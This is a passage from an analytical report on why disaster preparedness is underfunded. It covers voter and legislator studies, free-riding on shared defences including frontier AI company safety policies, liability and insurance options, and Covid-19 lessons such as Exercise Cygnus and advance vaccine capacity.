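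People may not vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballots. Between 1990 and 2022, legislatures put 11 measures devoted to preparing for natural disasters before voters at general elections. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums, but one more defeat would have put their pass rate slightly below the average. Only one of the measures, a California flood-protection bond in 2006, had a statewide poll. In the poll, 59.6% of decided voters said they would support the bond, and it passed with 64.3% of the vote. The vote came a year after Hurricane Katrina, when people still clearly remembered the dangers of weak levees.

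In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. Without further information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparation, which suggests that voters are slightly less keen on preparation than on relief.

Bechtel and Mannino tested whether people undervalue preparation because they don't know how well it works. They told a randomly chosen third of the sample that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparation from $44.4 million to $49.7 million, but people still gave about half the budget to relief. Another third read about the kinds of relief a government can provide, which made no detectable difference.

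In a second experiment, price had a similarly small effect on support. Respondents considered a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million. Support averaged 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million.

Living through disasters didn't seem to make people favor preparation, either. Respondents who reported suffering most from past disasters gave preparation only $0.6 million more than those who had suffered least, well within the margin of error. Official records of damage and injuries where they lived predicted their answers no better. Patience mattered a little, with the most patient respondents giving about $2 million more than the least patient.

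Bechtel and Mannino treat the 48% as evidence of public reluctance, while Gilens and colleagues treat it as evidence of support. Which reading is right depends on what the figure is compared with. It may well be too low given how much more preparation saves, but it is high compared with actual spending. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. A government that followed its median voter would have spent nearly equal amounts, so voters' preferences may explain why the balance isn't ideal, but they can't explain a ratio that large.

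### What legislators think voters want

Politicians might still neglect preparation if they misread their voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports a national survey experiment on the public and state legislators. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues, when members of the public were told what their state spent and what past disasters had cost it, they wanted spending on preparedness and on relief each to be about six times as high.

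A policy brief on the study, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that the legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than about preparedness. They also told Anderson and colleagues that they respond less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. Better polling could correct their view of what the public wants, but they would still give voters' views on preparedness less weight than their views on relief.

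Better polling may not correct the first problem either. In *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) describes a field experiment on state legislators and concludes that most do not care about learning what the public thinks. Over two years, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered legislators unusually detailed polling of their own constituents on matters such as gun control and infrastructure. An overwhelming majority weren't interested, and those who looked at the results understood their constituents no better afterwards, the two wrote in Salon (*Do politicians actually care about your opinions?*, 2019). The issues Salon listed did not include disaster spending, but legislators seem unlikely to study polls more closely on a subject that gets less attention.

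Gilens and colleagues also suggest, though they did not test this, that relief is funded more readily because the people who need it ask for it. A family with a flooded house will call its representative, but a family that a new drain will save from a flood in ten years has no reason to call anyone.

### The preparedness paradox

When preparation works, little happens, and the result can look the same as if the danger had been exaggerated. People may then conclude that the danger was never serious, which is known as the preparedness paradox. The usual example is the Year 2000 bug. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle dates after 1999, few important systems failed, and many people decided that the threat had been a hoax. They had some reason for doubt. Some countries that had done much less also came through well, so part of the money was probably wasted.

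To test how much this matters to voters, Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, surveyed 810 people in 2018 in a part of southern Malawi that floods almost every year. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament who had dealt with a recent flood. The descriptions varied at random and listed each candidate's efforts separately from the results. For instance, one candidate might have worked hard on a preparedness plan that failed to limit the damage, while the other had done little, but had donated money to the village afterwards.

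Respondents rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparation, and the difference was statistically significant. But when a plan had limited the damage, they valued it about as much as a donation to the village. Hartmann concludes that voters like preparation that works but doubt that it will. Corruption didn't seem to explain the doubt, because respondents rewarded preparation similarly whether or not the candidate had a record of corruption. Respondents who happened to see more candidates whose hard work had produced results tended to reward preparation more, though Hartmann calls this evidence only suggestive.

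This could help reconcile the American studies. Gilens and colleagues told respondents whether the governor had raised spending on prevention, and defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", which may have led respondents to assume that the spending would work. The voters in Healy and Malhotra's records had no such help, and would have had to notice that a flood did less damage than it might have, then connect this with a grant from years before.

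### Short terms, small risks and visible victims

There is little evidence that politicians' short terms explain weak preparation, although the explanation is popular. If voters ignored preparation because its benefits arrive under a later president, they should still reward projects that start and finish within one presidential term. Those projects made up about 45% of preparedness spending, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored them too. Relief just before an election also did not win noticeably more votes than relief spread over three years.

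Four US states randomly assign state senators two-year or four-year terms. In *Electoral Proximity and Issue-Specific Responsiveness*, Pomirchy (2023) compared how closely the two groups followed their constituents' views in more than 2,000 votes and found no significant difference. He wasn't studying preparedness, and the results might differ for a project whose benefits take twenty years to arrive. But his findings give little reason to expect longer terms alone to fix the problem.

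People may also treat a very small risk as zero. Chevalier suggested something like this about asteroids. But this tendency can't explain much of what Healy and Malhotra found, because the disasters in their data were common. In 95% of cases, a county had suffered at least one event costing $50,000 or more in the three years before an election. Bechtel and Mannino's respondents who thought a disaster likely in their own county allocated almost exactly as much to preparation as those who thought it unlikely. So raising people's estimate of a familiar risk may do little by itself to increase support for preparation. Neither study can show how people respond to a one-in-a-thousand chance of something they have never seen.

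Another possible explanation is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to help a particular person than to protect a larger number of people who can't yet be named. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward direct payments fits this effect, but the people who got the money may simply have voted for the party that sent it. Hartmann's experiment offers a stronger hint, because visiting the disaster site and talking to the victims won a candidate more support than any other action, including donating money and limiting the damage. Still, most of the Americans whom Gilens and colleagues surveyed preferred prevention, even though nobody could tell them whom it would save. Sympathy for victims may affect what politicians do after a flood more than what voters want in a budget.

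### Which of these causes apply to AI?

The preparedness paradox is especially strong for AI. Suppose a country replaces its hospitals' old computers and no AI-assisted attack shuts the hospitals down. The replacements may have worked, the attackers may have gone elsewhere, or the danger may have been overstated. Voters would also have good reason for the kind of doubt Hartmann found, because resilience measures are still largely untested against AI.

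The benefits of preparation are easier to see for some harms than for others. If attackers hit two neighbouring hospitals and only the one with new equipment stays open, everyone nearby will see that the equipment helped. An engineered pandemic would allow no such comparison within a country, because it would reach everybody. Anderson and colleagues found that past losses can persuade people to support preparation. A minister can therefore cite the damage WannaCry did to the National Health Service, or Covid-19, but has no past losses to cite for a kind of AI disaster that has never happened.

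Governments may have less to gain politically from relief after a cyberattack than after a flood. A farmer who loses a crop receives a payment, but a patient whose scan is delayed by a week probably doesn't. If voters reward governments for such payments, compensating a hospital trust might win few votes. Hospital security would then compete for money more with the rest of the budget than with relief. A pandemic would be different, since governments would again be likely to send money to households. Short terms in office look like a lesser obstacle to hospital security, because a government can replace a hospital's computers between elections.

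Applying these findings to AI is an inference, since the studies covered floods, storms and ordinary epidemics, and none asked people to pay for protection against AI. Polls that find widespread worry about AI don't show that people would pay for it either. Bechtel and Mannino's respondents could think a disaster likely and still give no more money to preparation, and the same may be true of people who tell a pollster that AI frightens them.

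Pollsters would learn more by asking people to divide a fixed budget between preparing for AI-enabled attacks and helping the victims, and then asking whether they would accept a specific tax rise to pay for the preparation. They should tell a random half of respondents what is and isn't known about how well the measures work. If that half still supported preparation, politicians could no longer cite public indifference as a reason not to act. But private companies own many of the systems at risk, and each would still have a reason to leave shared defences to someone else.

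## Why do companies and countries leave shared defences underfunded?

Suppose ten firms rely on the same free software, and a security audit of it would cost 4 units of money. The audit would save each firm 1 unit in expected losses, or 10 units in total. But a firm that bought the audit alone would spend 4 units to save 1, so if each firm decides for itself, none will buy it.

The firms could split the bill, each paying 0.4 and gaining 0.6 overall. But a firm that free-rides, paying nothing while the others pay, gains the full 1. Free-riding doesn't always prevent the audit, because five firms could pay 0.8 each and still gain 0.2. But each of those five would rather let other firms pay, so they may never reach a deal.

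The result changes if one firm has much more to lose. Suppose one of the ten is a bank, and the audit would save it 6. The bank will pay the whole 4, and the other nine firms will benefit for free. Suppose a second audit, also costing 4, would save every firm half as much as the first. It would be worth 3 to the bank and 4.5 to the other nine together, so the group should buy it, but the bank won't buy it alone. A large user may therefore pay for some shared protection, but less than the group needs.

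Large companies depended on OpenSSL, free software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, but a handful of people maintained it with very little money. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could expose passwords and encryption keys. A group of large technology companies agreed to share the cost of maintaining the software only after that disclosure.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

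How free-riding affects a shared defence depends on how individual efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian compares three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

In the total-effort case, protection depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when many firms search the same software for flaws. Varian shows that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, but less than would be best for the group. If more identical firms join, the best amount of work rises because more firms benefit, but the amount they do stays the same, so the shortfall grows.

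In the weakest-link case, protection depends on the least careful member. If nine suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and a tenth doesn't, an attacker can buy from the tenth, so extra screening by the other nine achieves little. The member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member.

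Paying the reluctant member can solve this. Suppose screening would cost the tenth supplier 3 but be worth only 1 to it. The other nine could cover the missing 2 by paying about 0.22 each. But most of the people a pandemic would harm are not DNA suppliers, so governments have a stronger reason than the other suppliers to pay for screening or require it.

In the best-shot case, one successful effort protects everyone, as with a vaccine design that any factory can copy. Each country may wait for another to pay for the design. If no single country would gain more than the cost, nobody pays, even if the world would gain many times the cost. If a country does pay, it is the one that wants the design most, which may not be the one that could develop it most cheaply. Making the doses is closer to the total-effort case, because supply depends on the combined output of many factories.

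Announcing plans early can help or hurt, depending on the type of defence. With a weakest-link defence, a party that commits early to taking care assures the others that it is worth doing the same. With a total-effort defence, the party that would gain most can announce that it won't contribute and leave the job to someone with less to gain, who will do less.

### Do AI companies plan a joint response?

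Many AI companies publish frontier safety policies, which describe how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), argues that these policies focus on preventing harm and neglect how AI companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed.

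Mengesha explains the underfunding as a public-goods problem. A company that keeps staff on standby or slows down a release bears the cost itself, while the benefits spread across society. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment limits their options and weakens their position with regulators and rivals. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avert a catastrophe if they contributed enough between them. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, even though they understood the stakes.

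The policies largely match his description. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them under nine headings, such as capability thresholds, protection against theft of the model and conditions for halting development. None of the headings covers joint responses to incidents, although a comparison of common elements could miss something that only one or two companies do. The section on incidents in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that internal teams investigate and contain them, and that the company reports them to the authorities where the law requires it. It doesn't describe how OpenAI would work with other companies or with a hospital under attack.

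Companies cooperate more outside the policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an agreement under which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements but doesn't describe them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had found it unclear how the agreement was used in detail. The companies may use what they learn to improve their incident plans, but the affected developer still leads the response. The Forum warns that a duty to report incidents doesn't create the capacity to deal with them.

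Newer policies also go a little further than the 2023–2025 versions that Mengesha cites. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to advising policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats once its models can help design new biological or chemical weapons. That advice would be useful, but someone else would have to pay to act on it.

Mengesha is right that companies have done little to plan a joint response, but cost can't be the whole explanation, because they do little to exchange plans either, which he describes as the cheapest kind of coordination available. A better explanation is that they want to keep their options open. Some may also think that responding to an attack on a hospital is the government's job.

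Free-riding affects prevention too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a company benefits when its competitors improve their security but would rather not pay to improve its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and warns that some safeguards will protect society only if every relevant developer provides similar protection. When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind may consider which models are already public, and if similar ones have few safeguards, it treats the extra risk from its own as probably low. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the safeguards of the least careful developer become the standard for all of them.

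Anthropic's policy calls this a "collective action problem". The company had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to following the industry recommendations by itself. The research organisation GovAI worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but it also thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises the company won't follow.

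Public agreements have so far left much of this problem unsolved. In September 2026, several AI leaders said that development should slow down, which would give defenders more time. The leaders' proposals depended on rivals cooperating and, to some extent, on government regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, which are mostly about how each company runs itself (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

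### Making developers pay for the harm

Legal liability can give a company a reason to protect other people. If one of the ten firms had to pay for everyone's losses from the shared software, the audit would save that firm 10 and cost it 4, so it would pay for the audit. Varian finds that, in the total-effort case, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. For some AI-enabled attacks that may be the developer, which can add a safeguard once, while thousands of hospitals would each have to strengthen their own defences.

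AI developers currently don't pay for all the harm their models enable. Suppose a gang uses an open-weight model to break into a hospital, and the hospital has to postpone a patient's operation. The patient probably can't find out which model the gang used. Even if she can, the developer may blame the gang, the person who removed the model's safeguards or the hospital's old computers. Her loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. If a very large disaster caused $1 trillion of damage, a developer worth $100 billion couldn't cover the other $900 billion, so it has little financial reason to take that part into account.

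Making the developer pay for everything could also backfire, because a hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to replace its computers. Strict liability applies even to a party that was careful. Varian finds that it generally doesn't produce enough effort in the weakest-link case, where everyone has to take care. He recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. Each party then does best by meeting the standard if the others do.

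A court would first have to decide what the standard should be, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. The threat of lawsuits can also make companies less willing to warn each other about flaws, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. A law could reduce this problem by protecting information that companies share for safety.

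Insurance could make developers pay for risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. But insurers usually set prices using past losses, and there have been few large AI disasters. They also limit how much they will pay out, so the public would still bear much of the cost of a catastrophe.

Mengesha proposes a different use of bonds and insurance. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating which events would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. They would put up money in advance and lose it if one of those events occurred and they failed to act, even if nobody could prove that a particular model had caused the harm.

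A company could avoid losing its bond by promising very little, so Mengesha would reward better plans, for example with access to public computing or government contracts. He accepts that some companies might still file detailed plans that they can't or won't carry out. He doesn't say how large the bonds should be, and a small one would make little difference to a company in a race worth billions.

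A compulsory levy would deal with free-riding more directly. A government could collect 0.4 from each of the ten firms to buy the audit, and no firm could opt out. Common safety rules have a similar advantage, because each company knows that its rivals must pay too. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan that includes independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagree about the US government's role. Independent testing would help with prevention, but it wouldn't fund defences such as new computers for a hospital.

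### Who is short of money?

Not everyone underspends on defence. A bank loses money when its own systems fail, so it has good reason to protect them. Zaremba writes that many large companies can spend heavily on their own cyber defences, so the OpenAI Foundation expects to focus much of its cyber work on organisations with fewer resources.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that resilience can also be a competitive advantage. A firm or country that is slower to develop advanced AI could still come out ahead if it suffers less from accidents and misuse. This gives firms a reason to protect themselves, but it can discourage them from paying for shared defences, because a firm gains no advantage over its rivals from an audit that protects them all equally.

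The shortfall may therefore be greatest among small utilities, hospitals, volunteer software maintainers and poor countries, though not all for the same reason. The volunteers are short of money partly because large firms use their work without paying for it. Those firms could easily pay for an audit, and a levy would make them do so. A rural hospital may be unable to afford new equipment. Making it liable for harm to its patients could leave it with even less money for repairs, so a grant would probably help more.

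*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) notes that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. It warns that the same pattern is repeating with AI.

Cheaper attacks could widen the security gap between large and small organisations. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the outcome depends on what each side's effort costs relative to what that side stands to gain. If defence is cheap enough by this measure, the attacker gives up. Otherwise, the defender does all it can and the attacker keeps going. If AI lowers the cost of attacks, a small utility that now deters attackers could lose that ability, while a bank that also uses AI to lower its defence costs might keep it.

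Detecting outbreaks in poor countries is another weakest-link problem, because an outbreak that one country detects late can spread to many others. Rich countries would gain from paying for better laboratories in poor countries, but each would gain just as much if another rich country paid.

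## Which advance preparations helped in the Covid-19 pandemic, and which did not?

When Covid-19 appeared at the end of 2019, the United Kingdom looked like one of the best-prepared countries in the world. The Global Health Security Index had ranked it second that October. The index scores countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and vulnerability to biological threats. The UK government had also rehearsed a pandemic in 2016. By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid.

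### A rehearsal for a different disease

The rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local services and prisons. They had to manage the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid, describes what happened to the exercise's results. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed pandemic influenza with a sub-committee of the National Security Council. They agreed to consider more radical ways to control transmission and whether to encourage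 non-essential workers to stay at home. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's conclusion, and the sub-committee never met again.

A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over the work. Its plan left out both ideas that the sub-committee had agreed to consider. The work fell a year behind schedule, partly because the health department was short of staff and money. The board then held no meetings from November 2018 to November 2019, and next met on 23 January 2020. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

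Acting on all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap. Cygnus began in week seven of a simulated pandemic, so nobody practised stopping a virus early. The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. No exercise in any of the four nations had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing, regarded a few hundred cases of the most dangerous infections as "large scale". The health department had begun to study how East Asian countries quarantined people, but paused the project when it had to prioritise its workload.

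Hallett therefore concludes that the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic. She accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable threat, and that nobody could reasonably expect full preparation for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid. But she criticises officials for planning for influenza and effectively ignoring everything else, even though two other coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks of SARS in 2002–03 and MERS from 2012.

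After a serious MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It used both when Covid arrived in January 2020. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing fast and took only days to find people who might have been exposed. Britain had to build mass testing from scratch during the emergency. Hallett thinks it should have paid for a system in advance, despite the significant cost.

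### Did the index predict deaths?

One country's failure doesn't show that the index was useless, so researchers compared scores with deaths across many countries. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* used deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a weak correlation of 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means deaths rise exactly in line with scores. If preparation worked, the correlation should have been negative. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests found that the index had failed.

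The correlation between countries' index scores and their Covid-19 deaths depends heavily on when it is measured. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) looked at the major European Union countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per head, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 the correlation had reversed to −0.55. The early figures probably reflected where the virus arrived first as much as how well each country coped with it.

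Counting is a second problem, because a country with good laboratories finds more of its Covid deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* tried to correct for this. After adjustment for income, each 10% increase in the index score was associated with about 3% more reported deaths 300 days after a country's first case. Adjusting for deaths that countries had missed changed this to 7% fewer deaths, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for the age of the population as well changed it to 10% fewer, with a margin of error from no effect to about 19% fewer.

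*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured excess deaths rather than reported Covid deaths. For each of 59 countries, it compared deaths from all causes from 2020 to 2024 with the number projected from the 2015–2019 trend. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the relationship was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored 58 out of 100 on average and emerging ones 47, so much of the apparent link between scores and deaths may simply reflect the advantage of being a rich country.

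That doesn't prove that preparation made no difference among similar countries. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a moderate effect hard to detect. Jang and colleagues also used the 2021 edition of the index, whose scores may partly reflect what countries did after the pandemic began. Two of its six components, early detection and the general risk environment, were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2021. The early detection result fits what happened in South Korea and Taiwan. Still, a government can learn little from its overall rank about how it will do compared with its neighbours.

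### Research and early factories

The most successful preparation was research that began long before Covid. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Britain was the first country to approve a vaccine. It did so in December 2020, less than a year after doctors in Wuhan reported the first cluster of cases. Glennerster, Che and colleagues, in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, credit decades of work on vaccines, coronaviruses and mRNA technology. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that lead the body's cells to make a piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. To target a new virus, a manufacturer can change the instructions and keep most of the production process.

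The researchers who did this work didn't need to guess which virus would come next. By one estimate that Glennerster and colleagues cite, Covid vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year of use. They value each life at $1.3 million, a worldwide average that is far below the $10 million that US agencies use, because most people live in poorer countries. At that value, the vaccines were worth more than $18 trillion, counting only the lives saved.

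Governments also paid for factories before they knew which vaccines worked. A company normally waits for approval before it builds much capacity, because about 70% of vaccine programmes fail in clinical trials and a factory for a failed vaccine may be worthless. In a pandemic, waiting does much more harm than wasting a factory, but most of that harm falls on people other than the company, which would have to pay for the factory itself. Covid vaccines sold for $6 to $40, whereas in early 2021 the capacity to make one course a year was worth about $5,800 to society.

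Operation Warp Speed, which the United States launched in May 2020, contracted with most developers to pay directly for much of their early manufacturing capacity and to buy the vaccine if it succeeded. The direct payment moved the risk of failure to the government, and the promised purchase gave the company a reason to finish the vaccine. A high price alone would not have been enough, because a company that earns the same price in June as in March has little reason to hurry. Penalties for late delivery would not have worked well either, because a penalty close to the true cost of delay would bankrupt most firms.

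Economists have put several values on the time that such spending can gain:

- Early investment in capacity brought Covid vaccines forward by three months and prevented $1.6 trillion of harm, or about $530 billion for each month.
- Having the capacity for 1.5 billion courses a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion, or about $430 billion a month.
- Having all the capacity of April 2021 three months sooner would have been worth $3 trillion, or $1 trillion a month.

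These are averages from models, and the first doses are worth more than later ones because they go to the people most at risk. Even if the lowest figure were ten times too high, a month would be worth $43 billion.

The model behind the first estimate also suggests that an average high-income country should have backed about 18 vaccines, at a cost of $144 per person and a benefit of $699 from a three-month gain. Warp Speed, which had a reputation for being aggressive, backed about a third as many. Variety matters as well as number, because vaccines of the same type tend to fail for the same reasons. Glennerster and colleagues compared portfolios drawn from the six vaccines in final trials by August 2020. The four with the best individual odds had a 63% chance of at least one success. Replacing one of them with an mRNA vaccine that had worse odds raised the chance to 66%.

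Production still limited how quickly people could be vaccinated. Nine months after the first approvals, fewer than half the world's people had been vaccinated, including only about 8% of people in Africa. Making enough vaccine for 70% of the world took roughly two years from the detection of the virus, and most of that time was spent on expanding production rather than discovery or approval.

### What would it be worth to build the capacity first?

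Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimate the value of having much of that production capacity ready before the next pandemic. They begin with how often pandemics happen. Severe ones are so rare that recent decades contain very few, but older records come from a world without antibiotics or modern hospitals. So they take the mix of mild and severe epidemics from records going back to 1600, and the frequency of epidemics from the last 20 years, seven of which had one large enough to detect:

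annual chance of a pandemic at least this severe = 7/20 × share of epidemics at least this severe

About 2.7% of epidemics in the paper's fitted distribution are at least as severe as Covid, which gives an annual chance of about 1%. This figure is uncertain because it treats Covid as having killed about 0.32 people per thousand each year, while the paper also lists 21.3 million deaths over three years, which would be about 0.9 per thousand each year. At that higher rate, the same formula would make Covid roughly a one-in-200-year event. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, gives a higher estimate, with a roughly 20% chance over the next decade of a respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as Covid.

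Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimate the cost of a pandemic by adding the value of the lives lost, the fall in economic output and the future earnings that children lose when schools close. They base their estimate of the fall in output on only five past outbreaks, including Zika and the 1918 influenza. They expect pandemics to cost the world an average of $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths. The total drops to $356 billion if pandemics are half as frequent as they assume, and rises to about $1.2 trillion if they are twice as frequent. Valuing the future more highly, with a discount rate of 2% a year instead of 4%, raises the total to $2.1 trillion.

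The proposed programme would spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards on factories, supplies and trained staff. About a third of the capacity would be for mRNA vaccines and the rest for other types, since nobody knows which type will work. Together with capacity added during the emergency, this would be enough to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months.

They compare this with a world in which governments wait for the pandemic and then do everything they can. Those governments still pay for factories before trials end, but shortages of equipment and materials limit production to 4.5 billion courses a year. Preparing in advance would cut the time to reach 70% by more than half. The net gain is more than $500 billion, after allowing for the chance that vaccines fail or people refuse them.

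At a 4% discount rate, spending $5 billion a year for ever is equivalent to spending $125 billion today, so the whole programme costs at most $185 billion, before subtracting any income from renting out the factories. It would still be worth funding if it prevented only half as much harm as estimated.

The benefits depend heavily on how vaccines work. In the model, vaccinating the most vulnerable 13% of people removes about 40% of the harm, vaccinating half removes 82%, and vaccinating 70% ends the pandemic. Covid vaccines didn't achieve the last step, because their protection against infection faded and vaccinated people could still pass on the virus. However, most of the modelled benefit comes before that point, and the actual vaccines still saved millions of lives. The size of the programme is also a little unclear, because the 2023 paper gives the extra capacity as 24 billion courses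 a year, while the later chapter by Glennerster and colleagues gives it as 24 billion doses, which would be half as much for a two-dose vaccine.

Countries could benefit without waiting for a global agreement. The United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, from a programme that covered only its own population, and Brazil would gain $15 billion from its own programme. Other countries would benefit too, because a country with its own factories competes less for scarce supplies and can export once it has vaccinated its people. Free-riding may still make the world's total capacity too small, but on these figures a large country has good reason to build some of its own.

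### Were bad decisions more harmful than bad plans?

Britain ranked high for preparedness, had run an exercise and had a playbook, yet it struggled more than it should have. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, Ngaire Woods of Oxford University drew on a report by Ciaran Martin and co-authors to argue that the likely cause was a dysfunctional political system rather than a lack of preparedness. In Germany and Australia, by contrast, national and regional leaders worked together in the first months on a common approach that left room for local differences.

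Woods wrote before the Inquiry's hearings on preparedness, which showed that the playbook was much worse than it had seemed. But the Inquiry's later findings support her point about the harm done by bad decisions. Hallett called February 2020 a "lost month", according to Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry found that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* gives this as a 48% reduction in first-wave deaths.

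A week matters so much because infections multiply. If they double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by:

2^(d/T)

With a doubling time of three and a half days, a week's delay produces four times as many infections and, if the lockdown then works equally well, about four times as many deaths. The Inquiry's 48% corresponds to only one doubling in the week, probably because the advice of 16 March had already slowed the spread. Because cases can grow this quickly, earlier action can also be milder. The Inquiry thinks that if the government had introduced its advisory measures sooner, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

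The 23,000 figure comes from modelling an earlier lockdown that didn't happen, and it covers only the first wave. Some people who would have survived until July might have caught the virus that autumn, before vaccines were available. The estimate also doesn't count the harm of another week of lockdown, though an earlier lockdown might have ended earlier too.

The autumn of 2020 is stronger evidence for Woods's view, because by then ministers knew what the virus could do. The Inquiry found that a short lockdown in England in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the one that began on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly, and its cases grew more slowly. The lack of a plan can explain some of the confusion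 in March, but it does little to justify the same delay six months later.

Yet poor preparation had also made good decisions harder. With so little testing, ministers couldn't see how far the virus had spread. Misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared also made them slower to recognise the danger, so a high rank may have done some harm. When the four governments turned to lockdown, none had prepared for one or properly examined how it would affect schools and vulnerable people, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

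The countries that acted fastest don't settle which explanation is right. Sharma and colleagues report that by the middle of January 2020 evidence was mounting that the virus spread between people, but many health authorities waited for definite proof. South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan moved sooner. South Korea's leaders deserve credit for that, but they also had laboratories that could carry out the mass testing they ordered. Britain could not have carried it out, even if a minister had ordered it on the same day.

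### Plans, stockpiles, capacity and quick decisions

A plan is easy to write, but it protects nobody until people can carry it out. The government virtually abandoned its 2011 strategy as soon as a real pandemic began. Hallett still wants a new strategy, but with a national exercise at least every three years and a list of actions published within six months of each exercise. Publication would make it harder for a board to stop meeting unnoticed. After Cygnus, even the association that represents local councils couldn't get the report until another body's lawsuit led to its release in 2020.

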